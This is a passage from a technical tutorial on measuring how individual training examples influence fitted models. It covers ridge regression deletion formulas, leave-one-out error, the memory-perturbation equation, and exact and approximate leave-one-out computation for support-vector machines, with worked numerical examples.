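DFBETA is the parameter shift with its sign reversed, so it is −0.458 for (5,1). Analysts often divide it by the parameter's standard error. DFFITS is the change in the example's own fitted value, divided by that value's standard error. With a single feature and no intercept, the two ratios are equal in size.

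The size of the shift in standard errors depends heavily on the noise estimate. If the estimate uses all four points (with three degrees of freedom), deleting (5,1) moves the slope by 2.1 standard errors. The three remaining points lie almost exactly on a line, so an estimate without (5,1) is far smaller, and the same shift comes to 16.6 standard errors. DFFITS conventionally uses the estimate without the example, because an outlier would otherwise inflate the noise estimate and make its own shift look smaller. Hellton and colleagues credit Walker and Birch (1988) with adapting DFFITS to ridge regression.

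Cook's distance combines the changes in all the fitted values into one number. It adds up their squares and divides by the number of parameters $p$ times the estimated noise variance $s^2$, taken from the full fit. In ordinary least squares this simplifies to

$$D_i=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2},$$

which separates the two ingredients that *Computation of the Generalized F Distribution* identifies in the statistic, a leverage component and a standardised residual. With a penalty the formula slightly overstates the distance, so it is safer to sum the squared changes directly. For the four points, in order, the distances are 0.004, 0.07, 0.47 and 4.3. A common rule of thumb is to inspect any example above 1, which here picks out only (5,1). The rule can miss an outlier that has a duplicate.

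### Leave-one-out prediction error from a single fit

The deletion formula also tells us how well the model predicts each example when it has not trained on it. Substituting the exact shift into the prediction for example $i$ gives

$$y_i-x_i^{\top}\theta_{-i}=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The residual at (5,1) is −1.375, but the leave-one-out error is −3.667, the same number that appeared in the relabelling argument. Across the four points, the average squared residual is 1.44, while the average squared leave-one-out error is 4.81. The average squared residual makes the model look much better than it is, mainly because (5,1) was used to fit the line from which its residual is measured.

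Statisticians call the sum of these squared errors the PRESS statistic. According to *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023), computing it takes the same order of time as one ridge fit, because it needs only the residuals and the leverages. Hastie shows that the leverages for every λ can be computed from one singular value decomposition of $X$ (a factorisation into perpendicular directions and their strengths). *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) advises against inverting the matrix explicitly, because factorisations are numerically safer.

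Preprocessing can make the shortcut inexact. Analysts usually leave the intercept unpenalised and often remove it by subtracting the means from the data. The means depend on the deleted example too, so the denominator becomes $1-h_i-1/n$, with $h_i$ computed from the centred data. With an unpenalised intercept added to the four-point model, (5,1) has a residual of −0.69 and a leave-one-out error of exactly −3. Omitting the $1/n$ would give −1.44. Rescaling each feature by its standard deviation also makes the shortcut inexact. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) notes that a formula applied to data standardised only once does not give true leave-one-out errors, because the scaling still uses the omitted example.

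#### The kernel version

Kernel ridge regression fits curves by comparing inputs. A kernel $k(x,x')$ scores the similarity of two inputs, and the $n\times n$ matrix $K$ holds the scores for every pair of training inputs. The model's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with coefficients $\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. Writing $A=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, Hastie gives the leave-one-out error as

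$$y_i-\hat y_{i,-i}=\frac{\alpha_i}{A_{ii}},$$

where $\hat y_{i,-i}$ is the prediction for example $i$ from the fit without it. This is the earlier formula in another form. With the ordinary product $xx'$ as the kernel and λ = 1, the coefficient of (5,1) is −1.375 and its diagonal entry is 0.375.

The same matrix can be used to compute the shift in the prediction at any other query. Deleting example $i$ changes the coefficients by $-A_{\cdot i}\,\alpha_i/A_{ii}$, where $A_{\cdot i}$ is column $i$ of $A$. This sets the deleted example's coefficient to zero and adjusts the others to compensate. The dot product of this change with the query's similarities to the training inputs is the exact shift in the query's prediction.

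A model with more parameters than examples can fit every label perfectly as λ approaches zero. Each residual then goes to 0 and each leverage to 1, so the ordinary formula $e_i/(1-h_i)$ becomes 0/0. The kernel formula still works as long as $K$ is invertible. A training error of zero doesn't show how much the fit depends on an example, because the leave-one-out error can still be large.

### What the penalty does to an example's influence

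Raising λ to 10 cuts the effect of deleting (5,1) from 0.458 to 0.196, because the penalty then supplies more of the curvature and the example supplies a smaller share.

| λ | Slope with all points | Leverage of (5,1) | Residual of (5,1) | Shift on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.487 | 0.641 | −1.436 | +0.513 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.625 | −1.375 | +0.458 |
| 10 | 0.388 | 0.510 | −0.939 | +0.196 |
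| 56 | 0.200 | 0.263 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.180 | +0.317 | −0.014 |

Leverage can only fall as λ grows, but the residual can move in either direction. A heavier penalty flattens the line, and at λ = 56 it passes exactly through (5,1), so deleting the point changes nothing. For larger λ, the line runs below the point, and deletion lowers the slope instead of raising it. For (3,3), going from λ = 1 to λ = 10 lowers the leverage from 0.225 to 0.184 but raises the residual from 1.575 to 1.837. The two changes nearly cancel, so the deletion shift shrinks only from −0.152 to −0.138. A penalty limits how far an example can move the fit for a given residual, but it does not guarantee that every example becomes less influential.

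All these shifts assume a fixed λ. In practice, analysts usually choose λ from the data, often by minimising the leave-one-out error, so deleting an example can also change the penalty. For the four points, the error is lowest near λ = 24, where the slope is 0.302. By the deletion formula, removing (5,1) at that λ raises the slope by 0.067. But the three remaining points lie on $y=x$, so an analyst who repeated the search without (5,1) would choose no penalty and get a slope of 1. That shift is about 0.70, roughly ten times the shift at fixed λ.

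Hellton and colleagues study this second route. They vary the weight of one example's error in the leave-one-out criterion and track how the λ that minimises the criterion changes. They call the example a shrinker if extra weight on it raises the selected λ, since a larger penalty means a simpler model, and an expander if extra weight lowers it. By this definition (5,1) is a strong shrinker. They also obtain the slope of the selected λ by implicit differentiation. Their weights affect only the criterion, so an example with weight zero is still used to fit the models that predict the others, whereas full deletion removes it from those fits too.

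### Sensitivity as error times variance

Leverage is also a measure of predictive variance in Bayesian ridge regression, which starts from a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it with the data. Hastie assumes Gaussian noise in the labels and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The updated distribution, the posterior, then has its mean at the ridge solution, with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the noise variance is 1, the posterior covariance is $H^{-1}$, so the variance of the prediction at $x_i$ is $x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$, which is the leverage.

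Nickl and colleagues use this to express the effect of deleting an example on its own prediction as a product:

$$x_i^{\top}(\theta_{-i}-\theta)=\underbrace{x_i^{\top}(H-x_ix_i^{\top})^{-1}x_i}_{\text{prediction variance}}\;\underbrace{(x_i^{\top}\theta-y_i)}_{\text{prediction error}}$$

The error is the prediction minus the label, the negative of the residual. The variance comes from the model fitted without the example. For (5,1), the variance is 25/15 = 1.667 and the error is 1.375. Their product is 2.29, which matches the rise in the prediction from 2.375 to 4.667 when the example is removed. The first-order estimate uses the variance with the example included, 0.625, and gives 0.86. An example therefore matters most when the model predicts it badly and the other data leave that prediction uncertain.

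### The memory-perturbation equation

In the Bayesian reading, the posterior is the prior multiplied by one factor for each example, so removing an example means dividing out its factor. For a Gaussian, this means subtracting the example's contributions from two stored quantities, $H\theta$ and $H$. In the four-point model, $H\theta = 19$ and $H = 40$. The point (5,1) contributed 5 and 25, so removing it leaves 14 and 15, which gives a slope of 14/15.

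For a neural network the factors are not Gaussian, and the division has no such simple form. Nickl and colleagues get around this with the Bayesian learning rule, an earlier result that describes many training algorithms as repeated updates of an approximate posterior. At each step, the approximation gives every example a factor of the convenient kind, which can again be subtracted. If $\eta_t$ denotes the stored quantities at step $t$ and $\mathcal M$ the set of deleted examples, the memory-perturbation equation is

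$$\hat\eta_t^{\setminus\mathcal M}-\eta_t=\rho\sum_{j\in\mathcal M}\tilde g_j(\eta_t).$$

The learning rate of the update, ρ, is often set to 1 for this purpose. The natural gradient, $\tilde g_j$, is the gradient of the example's expected loss, rescaled to suit the distribution. For ridge regression, the equation gives the exact deletion formula.

For a Gaussian approximation, a further simplification gives a parameter shift of $S_t^{-1}g_i$, where $S_t$ is the curvature estimate that the training algorithm maintains. With Newton's method, $S_t$ is the Hessian, and once training reaches a minimum, the shift is the usual first-order estimate. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, rescales each entry of the gradient by a running average of its past size, and the shift estimate for Adam uses the same rescaling. Plain stochastic gradient descent keeps no curvature estimate, so its shift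 estimate is the gradient alone. Each shift estimate amounts to reversing an update step on the example. The product of error and variance still applies, with the variance computed from the gradient of the model's output.

This makes it possible to score examples before training has reached a minimum, when the usual derivation does not apply. But the estimate uses only the example's gradient at the current step. Unlike retraining without the example, it does not follow the effects of earlier updates through the rest of training.

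Nickl and colleagues (2023) first compared the estimates at the end of training with the true changes from retraining. They used small networks, the largest with 895,000 parameters, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. They deleted 1,000 examples one at a time from each of the first two data sets and 100 from the third, retraining each time from the fitted parameters. The estimates roughly preserved the ranking of the true changes. Most examples had almost no effect. Of the few that had large effects, many looked mislabelled or ambiguous.

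They then used the estimates to predict generalisation, which is performance on data outside the training set. Adding error times variance to each training output approximates its leave-one-out output, and the summed loss on those outputs is the forecast. When they varied the strength of the penalty, the forecast tracked the measured test loss almost perfectly. It also tracked the test loss when they removed whole classes of clothing, with shirts and pullovers mattering most and bags and trousers least, even though the calculation used the gradient of a single example in place of each class's summed gradient.

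During training, the forecast matched the test loss well with an optimiser designed to maintain a good variance estimate. The match was worse with stochastic gradient descent and a separately computed curvature, and it worsened further when the network overfitted. These comparisons are weaker evidence for the individual scores than the retraining experiment, since many different sets of scores can add up to the same total loss. The optimiser's initial curvature was also chosen from four values so that the forecasts came out well. This setting affects the size of the variances, so the forecasts matched the level of the test loss partly because of tuning. In 2024, *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* applied the same equation to ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Its optimiser, IVON, supplied the variances as part of training,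 while for stochastic gradient descent and AdamW (a variant of Adam) they had to be constructed ad hoc.

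## Computing shifts in a support-vector machine

In ridge regression, deleting an example moves the fit unless the example's residual or leverage is zero. A support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, often depends on only a few examples near the boundary, so an analyst can delete many of the others without changing the model. The influence function doesn't reliably identify those few, because it can be exactly zero for an example whose deletion moves the boundary a long way.

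### The hinge loss and the dual coefficients

Each label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The machine computes $f(x)=w^{\top}x+b$ and predicts the class from its sign, so the boundary lies where $f(x)=0$. With a single input, $w$ is a slope; $b$ is the offset. The product $y_if(x_i)$ is positive when example $i$ lies on the correct side, and the hinge loss charges for any shortfall below 1:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)\bigr)$$

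The soft-margin machine, which tolerates some examples inside the gap or on the wrong side, minimises

$$J=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)\bigr).$$

The gap between $f=-1$ and $f=1$ has width $2/\lVert w\rVert$, so the penalty favours a wide gap, while $C$ sets the weight given to points that violate it. The offset carries no penalty.

The hinge loss is flat above its corner at $y_if(x_i)=1$ and has a constant slope below it. An example beyond the corner therefore doesn't pull on the boundary, and an example short of it pulls with the full strength $v_iC$. At the corner itself the loss has no single slope, and the example can exert any pull between these two values. The fit settles where the pulls balance:

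$$w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le v_iC$$

The dual coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the strength of example $i$'s pull, and it can't exceed $v_iC$. Replacing each dot product of two inputs with a kernel, as in kernel ridge regression, gives curved boundaries, and the results below still hold.

### Which examples respond to a change of weight

Cauwenberghs and Poggio (2000), in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, use these optimality conditions to sort the training data into three sets.

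| Kind of example | $y_if(x_i)$ | Coefficient | Effect of a small change in its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve example | above 1 | 0 | None |
| Margin vector | exactly 1 | between 0 and the cap | None |
| Error vector | below 1 | at the cap | Its pull changes, which usually shifts the boundary |

An example's weight affects the solution only through the cap on the example's pull. A reserve example has no pull, so changing its cap has no effect. A margin vector has just enough pull to stay at the edge of the gap, and changing its cap has no effect as long as the pull stays below the cap. An error vector's pull equals its cap, so any change in the cap changes the pull. In ridge regression, by contrast, an example's pull is its weight times its residual, so any change in the weight changes the pull.

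These statements are about small changes. Deleting a training example, however, lowers its cap to zero, and if the example is a margin vector, the cap always starts to bind before it reaches zero.

### A one-dimensional example

Take $C=10$ and four examples on a line, with the negative class at −3 and −1 and the positive class at 1 and 4. The gap between the classes runs from −1 to 1, so the slope is 1 and the boundary is at 0. The examples at −1 and 1 are margin vectors, each with a coefficient of 0.5. The other two are reserve examples.

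Deleting the example at 4 does not change the fit, but deleting the example at 1 leaves a gap from −1 to 4, so the slope falls to 0.4 and the boundary moves to 1.5. The table shows how the fit changes as the cap on the example at 1 falls from 10 to 0.

| Cap | Weight | Slope | Boundary | $f(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
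| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

Removing the first 95% of the example's weight doesn't change the fit. As the cap falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the example is an error vector and the slope falls linearly. At 0.2, the margin has widened enough to reach the example at 4, which becomes a margin vector and keeps the boundary at 1.5 as the cap falls further.

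At full weight, the influence function is zero for all four examples, so the first-order estimate is that deleting any one of them would leave the boundary unchanged. But deleting the example at 1 actually moves the boundary by 1.5.

The derivative can also overestimate the change. If the example at 1 started with a cap of 0.3, the slope would be 0.6 and would fall by 2 for each unit taken off the cap. Extending that rate to a cap of zero gives a slope of 0, but the true slope is 0.4 because the example at 4 keeps it from falling further.

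Changing an example's input has a different effect from changing its weight. A margin vector stays at the edge of the gap, so when it moves, the edge moves too. Moving the example at 1 to 1.2 shifts the boundary to 0.1, half as far as the example moved, and lowers the slope to 0.91. Relabelling the example as negative at its original position leaves a gap from 1 to 4 and puts the boundary at 2.5, farther than deletion does. An analyst who was concerned about measurement errors but checked only the weights would find no sensitivity.

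### The linear system for coefficients and offset

Between changes of category, the solution moves in a straight line, and a linear system gives its direction. Suppose the coefficient of example $c$ changes by $\Delta\alpha_c$, either because $c$ is an error vector whose cap is changing or because an analyst is removing it. The error vectors keep their coefficients at their caps and the reserve examples keep theirs at zero. Only the offset and the margin vectors' coefficients can adjust, and they must satisfy two requirements:

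- The pulls of the two classes still balance.
- Every margin vector stays exactly at the edge of the gap.

Write $S$ for the set of margin vectors (without $c$) and $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$, where $K$ is the kernel, or simply the dot product. In this notation, the system of Cauwenberghs and Poggio is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&y_S^{\top}\\ y_S&Q_{SS}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta b\\ \Delta\alpha_S\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}y_c\\ Q_{Sc}\end{pmatrix}\Delta\alpha_c .$$

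The top row is the balance of pulls, and each remaining row keeps one margin vector in place. The number of unknowns is the number of margin vectors plus one, however many examples the training set contains. Dividing the solution by $\Delta\alpha_c$ gives the sensitivities $\beta_b$ of the offset and $\beta_j$ of each margin vector's coefficient. Any example's value $y_if(x_i)$ then changes at the rate

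$$\gamma_i=Q_{ic}+\sum_{j\in S}Q_{ij}\beta_j+y_i\beta_b .$$

In the one-dimensional case, let $c$ be the example at 1, with its cap just below 0.5. The only other margin vector is at −1. By the top row, that vector's coefficient must change by the same amount as $c$'s, and the other row then gives $\Delta b=2\Delta\alpha_c$. Since $w$ is the sum of the two coefficients, it also changes by $2\Delta\alpha_c$. Lowering the cap by 0.1 therefore reduces both the slope $w$ and the offset $b$ by 0.2, as in the table.

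The same partition of the data can be used to compute derivatives with respect to $C$. The algorithm in *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) holds the coefficients at zero fixed, lets those at the cap move with $C$, and solves a linear system for the rest. It applies the implicit differentiation of the earlier sections only where the solution is smooth.

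### When examples change category

The linear system stops being valid as soon as an example moves from one set to another. The software therefore has to work out how far it can go before the next such move. As $\alpha_c$ changes, Cauwenberghs and Poggio check for these events:

- A margin vector's coefficient falls to zero, and it becomes a reserve example.
- A margin vector's coefficient reaches its cap, and it becomes an error vector.
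- An error vector or a reserve example arrives at the edge of the gap and becomes a margin vector.
- The changing coefficient reaches its target, which is zero for a deletion.

For a margin vector, the distance is how far its coefficient can move before reaching a limit, divided by the coefficient's sensitivity. For any other example, it is the gap between $y_if(x_i)$ and 1, divided by $\gamma_i$. The software takes the shortest distance, updates the sets and solves the new system.

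Consider again the deletion of the example at 1, which starts with a coefficient of 0.5.

| Possible event | Room left | Rate | Fall in $\alpha_c$ before it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of −1 reaches zero | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Example at −3 reaches the gap | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Example at 4 reaches the gap | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

The example at 4 reaches the margin first, when $\alpha_c$ has fallen to 0.2. With margin vectors at both −1 and 4, the new system gives $\Delta b=0$ and no change in the slope. As $\alpha_c$ falls the rest of the way to 0, the other coefficients adjust but the boundary does not move.

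In *Incremental Support Vector Learning*, Laskov, Gehl and colleagues (2006) point out that when no margin vectors remain, the system's matrix contains only a zero and cannot be inverted. They then shift the offset, which is free to move, until an example reaches the edge of the gap and can serve as a margin vector.

Recomputing the inverse at every event would be slow. Since examples join or leave the set one at a time, a relative of the Sherman-Morrison identity can update the inverse in time that grows with the square of the number of margin vectors. Laskov and colleagues found that a full step takes time quadratic in the number of examples learned so far. They made training 5 to 20 times faster by reorganising how the program stores its matrices. They also remarked that few practitioners knew the original algorithm, partly because the bookkeeping is hard to implement well.

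Other algorithms follow the same kind of path under broader changes. *Multi-parametric Solution-path Algorithm for Instance-weighted Support Vector Machines* (2010) gives each example its own cap and changes many caps at once. In one experiment, the examples in half the problem kept a cap of 10 while the cap for the less important examples rose from 0 to 10. The outputs $f(x)$ changed piecewise linearly, so the validation error could change only in jumps, when an output crossed zero. *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* (Hastie, Rosset and colleagues, 2004) uses a common cap $C$ and computes the solution for every value of $C$ with essentially the same amount of computation as a single fit.

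### Exact leave-one-out results

Running the path from an example's full coefficient down to zero gives its exact leave-one-out effect. Often an analyst wants only to know whether the machine would classify the example correctly after training without it. Cauwenberghs and Poggio shorten the calculation for that purpose:

1. If the example is a reserve example, record a correct classification and stop, because deleting it changes nothing.
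2. If the full machine already misclassifies the example, record an error and stop.
3. Otherwise, lower its coefficient step by step, updating the sets at each event. If $y_cf(x_c)$ drops below zero, record an error and stop. If the coefficient reaches zero first, record a correct classification.

The second rule works because $\gamma_c$ is never negative, which means that reducing an example's coefficient cannot make the machine fit that example better. For the example at 1, $f(1)$ falls by 4 for each unit taken off the coefficient, so $f(1)$ reaches zero when the coefficient is 0.25. The procedure records an error there, before the example at 4 becomes a margin vector.

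Checking every example this way takes a second pass through the data, which needs about as much time and memory as the incremental training. Cauwenberghs and Poggio reported the same results as other solvers, at similar speeds, on data sets of up to several thousand examples.

Franc, Laskov and Müller (2008), in *Stopping Conditions for Exact Computation of Leave-One-Out Error in Support Vector Machines*, list a further check that can settle some examples without any path. Let $\xi_i$ be an example's hinge loss and $R^2$ an upper bound on $K(x,x)-K(x,x')$ over all pairs of inputs. If the machine has at least one margin vector and

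$$2\alpha_iR^2+\xi_i<1,$$

it will still classify example $i$ correctly after the deletion. The check is cheap but cautious. Among the four examples on the line, $R^2$ must be at least 28, so the left side is at least 28 for both margin vectors and the check settles neither.

For the unsettled examples, Franc and colleagues retrain only until further training can no longer change the predicted class of the left-out example, instead of using the usual rule of stopping when the solution is nearly optimal. They report speedups of up to 13 times with a linear kernel. When they kept the usual rule but loosened it too far, leave-one-out error grossly underestimated the true error of the models whose settings it was used to choose.

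### Sensitivity as a squared distance

An example's effect on its own output, $\gamma_c$, has a geometric meaning. Cauwenberghs and Poggio show that solving the linear system is equivalent to finding the combination of margin vectors closest to example $c$, subject to the balance of pulls. That constraint makes the multipliers of the margin vectors add up to 1:

$$\gamma_c=\min_{\sum_j\lambda_j=1}\Bigl\lVert x_c-\sum_{j\in S}\lambda_jx_j\Bigr\rVert^2$$

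The combinations of margin vectors whose multipliers add up to 1 form a flat surface, which is a point for one margin vector, a line for two, and a plane for three. The sensitivity is the squared distance from the example to this surface. With a kernel, the distance is measured in the kernel's feature space.

On the line, the example at 1 is 2 units from the only other margin vector, at −1, and the square of this distance, $2^2=4$, is the rate found above. Once the example at 4 becomes a margin vector, the surface is the whole line. The example at 1 then lies on the surface, since 1 = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4, and its sensitivity drops to zero. The bottom rows of the table are therefore identical, even though the example at 1 is an error vector there.

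The margin vectors fix the value of $f$ at their own positions, and so at every point on the surface through them. They constrain $f$ only weakly at an example far from that surface. The example's squared distance to the surface therefore replaces the prediction variance in the ridge formula, and the coefficient replaces the error. Error vectors contribute to the boundary's position but don't enter the distance, because their contributions are constant and can't offset a change.

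In a linear machine with $p$ inputs, $p+1$ margin vectors in general position determine the slope vector and offset. Every distance is then zero, and the influence function with respect to weights is zero for every training example. The solution still depends on the data, since deleting or moving margin vectors changes it.

### The span estimate

If no other example changed category during a deletion, the sensitivity would stay constant all the way down. The total effect would then be the coefficient times the squared distance. Chapelle and Vapnik (1999), in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, prove this result, using a quantity that Vapnik and Chapelle had defined in earlier work:

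$$y_p\bigl(f(x_p)-f_{-p}(x_p)\bigr)=\alpha_p\,S_p^2$$

Here $f_{-p}$ is the machine trained without support vector $p$. The span, $S_p$, is the distance from $x_p$ to the allowed combinations of the other margin vectors. Its full definition also requires each combination to keep all the coefficients between zero and the cap, but this restriction is unnecessary under the assumption that no example changes category.

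The coefficient alone can be misleading because it doesn't show whether other examples could replace the deleted one. If a margin vector has a near-duplicate among the other margin vectors, its span is close to zero, so deleting it has little effect, however large its coefficient. For a machine without an offset, Chapelle and Vapnik also quote an upper bound by Jaakkola and Haussler, $\alpha_pK(x_p,x_p)$, which uses the example's distance from the origin and no information about the other examples.

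For the example at 1, the span formula predicts a fall of 0.5 × 4 = 2, from 1 to −1, but the true value after deletion is −0.2. The estimate gives the correct class but overstates the fall because it doesn't account for the example at 4 becoming a support vector. Cauwenberghs and Poggio describe a similar approximation from statistical physics as extending the first segment of their path. They found it satisfactory in most cases, but not all.

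Chapelle and Vapnik acknowledge that the support vectors do change in most deletions, but say that few examples usually violate the assumption. They tested whether the rule, which counts a leave-one-out error whenever $\alpha_pS_p^2$ is at least $y_pf(x_p)$, predicts test error. They chose the width of a kernel using 7,291 handwritten digits, split into training sets of 317, and chose $C$ using breast-cancer data, with 200 training examples at a time. The predicted and measured error curves were almost identical, and their minima coincided. Computing the spans took about as long as training. The result supports using the rule to choose settings, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is right about each example, because errors on individual examples can cancel in a total count.

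The span also connects this machine to ridge regression. Without an offset, a margin vector's squared span is $1/(K_S^{-1})_{pp}$, where $K_S$ holds the kernel values among the margin vectors. The predicted fall is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha_p}{(K_S^{-1})_{pp}},$$

which has the same form as the leave-one-out error in kernel ridge regression with the penalty reduced to zero. The machine fits its margin vectors exactly, just as unpenalised kernel regression fits its labels exactly, and deleting one of them releases the fit at that point.

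### Why the ordinary formula fails at the hinge

The formula $H^{-1}g_i$ requires a gradient and a Hessian, but the hinge loss has neither at its corner. Away from the corner, the loss is linear, so its second derivative is zero and the Hessian comes only from the penalty on $w$. If the offset is unpenalised, this Hessian is not invertible.

Without an offset, the Hessian is the identity matrix, and the formula for deleting an error vector subtracts its contribution from $w$. This assumes that the margin vectors' contributions stay fixed. The predicted fall in the example's own output is therefore $\alpha_iK(x_i,x_i)$, which is Jaakkola and Haussler's upper limit. A squared distance from $x_i$ to the margin vectors should replace $K(x_i,x_i)$.

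Margin vectors cause a further problem in software, because a solver with finite precision seldom puts one exactly on the corner. The ordinary gradient then gives it the full pull $C$ if it lands slightly inside the gap and no pull if it lands slightly outside. For the example at 1, the computed coefficient is therefore 10 or 0, when the true coefficient is 0.5.

Koh and Liang showed the failure on a linear support-vector machine trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They set the derivatives at the corner to zero and estimated how deleting each training image would change the loss on a misclassified test image. They then removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and retrained the model. The estimated changes were considerably larger than the actual ones.

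They repaired the calculation by replacing the hinge with a smooth curve. Writing $s$ for $y_if(x_i)$, the smoothed loss is

$$t\,\log\!\left(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. Its second derivative is $1/(4t)$ at the corner and falls off quickly on either side. With $t=0.001$, an example on the corner therefore adds a curvature of 250, and examples away from it add almost none. The Hessian now records that margin vectors resist movement. Koh and Liang kept the parameters of the original machine and used the smoothed loss only to compute the influence. The correlation with the true changes in hinge loss was 0.95, and it was still 0.91 with $t=0.1$.

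*Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* (2025) smooths the loss with the same curve, but only for the example whose weight is changing. It keeps the hinge and its division into three sets for the other examples.

Smoothing makes the derivative computable, but the derivative still describes only a small change in weight. With $t=0.001$, the first-order estimate for deleting the example at 1 is a change in slope of about −0.0005, while the true change is −0.6. The estimate is too small because it includes the example's own large curvature, which deletion would remove. Koh and Liang could not have seen this error in examples with estimates near zero, because they retrained only for the examples with the largest estimated influence.

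### Smoothing with a Newton step

A Newton-step estimate avoids the problem by computing the Hessian without the deleted example. In the one-dimensional case with a smoothed hinge, it predicts a slope of about 0 and an output of −1 at the deleted example. This output matches the span formula, and the predicted class is correct.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions*, work out what this estimate becomes as the smoothing shrinks to nothing. They consider any loss made of smooth pieces joined at corners, combined with a smooth regulariser. For an example away from a corner, the estimated prediction after its deletion is

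$$x_i^{\top}\theta_{-i}\approx x_i^{\top}\theta+\frac{W_i}{1-W_i\ell_i''}\,\ell_i',$$

where $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. The quantity $W_i$ is the leverage-like term $x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$, reduced by whatever the examples at corners already determine. If the loss has no corners and equals half the squared error, $W_i$ is the leverage and the formula is the exact one for ridge regression.

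For a linear support-vector machine without an offset, the result simplifies to

$$y_if_{-i}(x_i)\approx y_if(x_i)-\alpha_id_i^2 .$$

Reserve examples have $\alpha_i=0$, so their outputs stay the same. For the others, let $M$ be the matrix with the margin vectors as rows:

$$d_i^2=\begin{cases}x_i^{\top}\bigl(I-M^{\top}(MM^{\top})^{-1}M\bigr)x_i&\text{for an error vector}\\[4pt]1\big/\bigl((MM^{\top})^{-1}\bigr)_{ii}&\text{for a margin vector}\end{cases}$$

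In both cases, $d_i$ is the distance from the example to the space spanned by the margin vectors, excluding the example itself. The formula for margin vectors is the span formula of Chapelle and Vapnik, derived in a different way. It has the same weakness, because the Newton step cannot account for a reserve example becoming a margin vector.

Wang and colleagues use a separate expression for the gradients of the margin vectors instead of the coefficients, but the penalty term has the wrong sign in the printed version. The printed expression would predict that, for a machine trained on a single positive example at $x=1$, deleting the example raises the output there from 1 to 2, but the output actually falls to 0. Reading the coefficients from the fitted machine avoids this error. Their longer paper, *Approximate Leave-One-Out for High-Dimensional Non-Differentiable Learning Problems* (2018),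 also covers models with an offset.

Wang and colleagues compared the approximate and exact leave-one-out risk for three models, including the support-vector machine, both when there were more examples than features and when there were fewer. The two risks were close, though the approximation could become less accurate when the penalty was very small. They timed the approximation on the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute values of the parameters. With 800 examples and 800 features, one fit took 0.56 seconds, the approximation took 0.77 seconds and exact leave-one-out took about 438 seconds.

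Approximations are not always this good when the loss has a corner. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Cross validation for penalized quantile regression with a case-weight adjusted solution path*, study models that predict a chosen percentile of the labels, using a loss with a corner at zero error. They found that approximate schemes worked poorly for extreme percentiles, and computed the exact leave-one-out scores by gradually lowering each example's weight to zero and tracking how the fitted model changed.

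Researchers have proved more about corners in the regulariser than about corners in the loss. Auddy, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Leave-one-out Cross Validation for Regression with $\ell_1$ Regularizers (extended version)*, bound the error partly by how much deletions change the set of non-zero parameters. For penalties like the lasso's, they prove that the error in the estimated risk goes to zero as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Their result does not cover the hinge loss.

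### Bounds that hold without retraining

An estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount, so guaranteed limits may be more useful when the question is only whether a prediction could change class. *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* (Okumura, Suzuki and Takeuchi, 2015) derives such limits for linear classifiers with a squared penalty and a convex, differentiable loss, such as the logistic loss or the squared hinge loss.

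The argument needs only convexity. Let $\Delta$ be the true parameter shift on deleting example $i$, and let the penalty be $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Subtracting the optimality condition of the old fit from that of the new one gives

$$\lambda\Delta+\sum_{j\ne i}\bigl(\nabla\ell_j(\theta_{-i})-\nabla\ell_j(\theta)\bigr)=g_i .$$

Now take the dot product of both sides with $\Delta$. Each term of the sum contributes a number that is zero or positive, because the gradient of a convex loss never decreases along the direction of travel. It follows that $\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\le g_i^{\top}\Delta$, which confines $\Delta$ to a ball with one end of a diameter at zero and the other at $g_i/\lambda$. For any query input $x$,

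$$\frac{x^{\top}g_i-\lVert x\rVert\lVert g_i\rVert}{2\lambda}\;\le\;x^{\top}\theta_{-i}-x^{\top}\theta\;\le\;\frac{x^{\top}g_i+\lVert x\rVert\lVert g_i\rVert}{2\lambda}.$$

If both limits leave the prediction on the same side of zero, the class cannot change. Okumura and colleagues average the losses, so deleting an example also slightly weakens their total penalty and adds terms to their limits. The same reasoning extends to the ordinary hinge without an offset if $-\alpha_iy_ix_i$ is used as the gradient. This reasoning gives the Jaakkola and Haussler limit again when applied to an example's own output.

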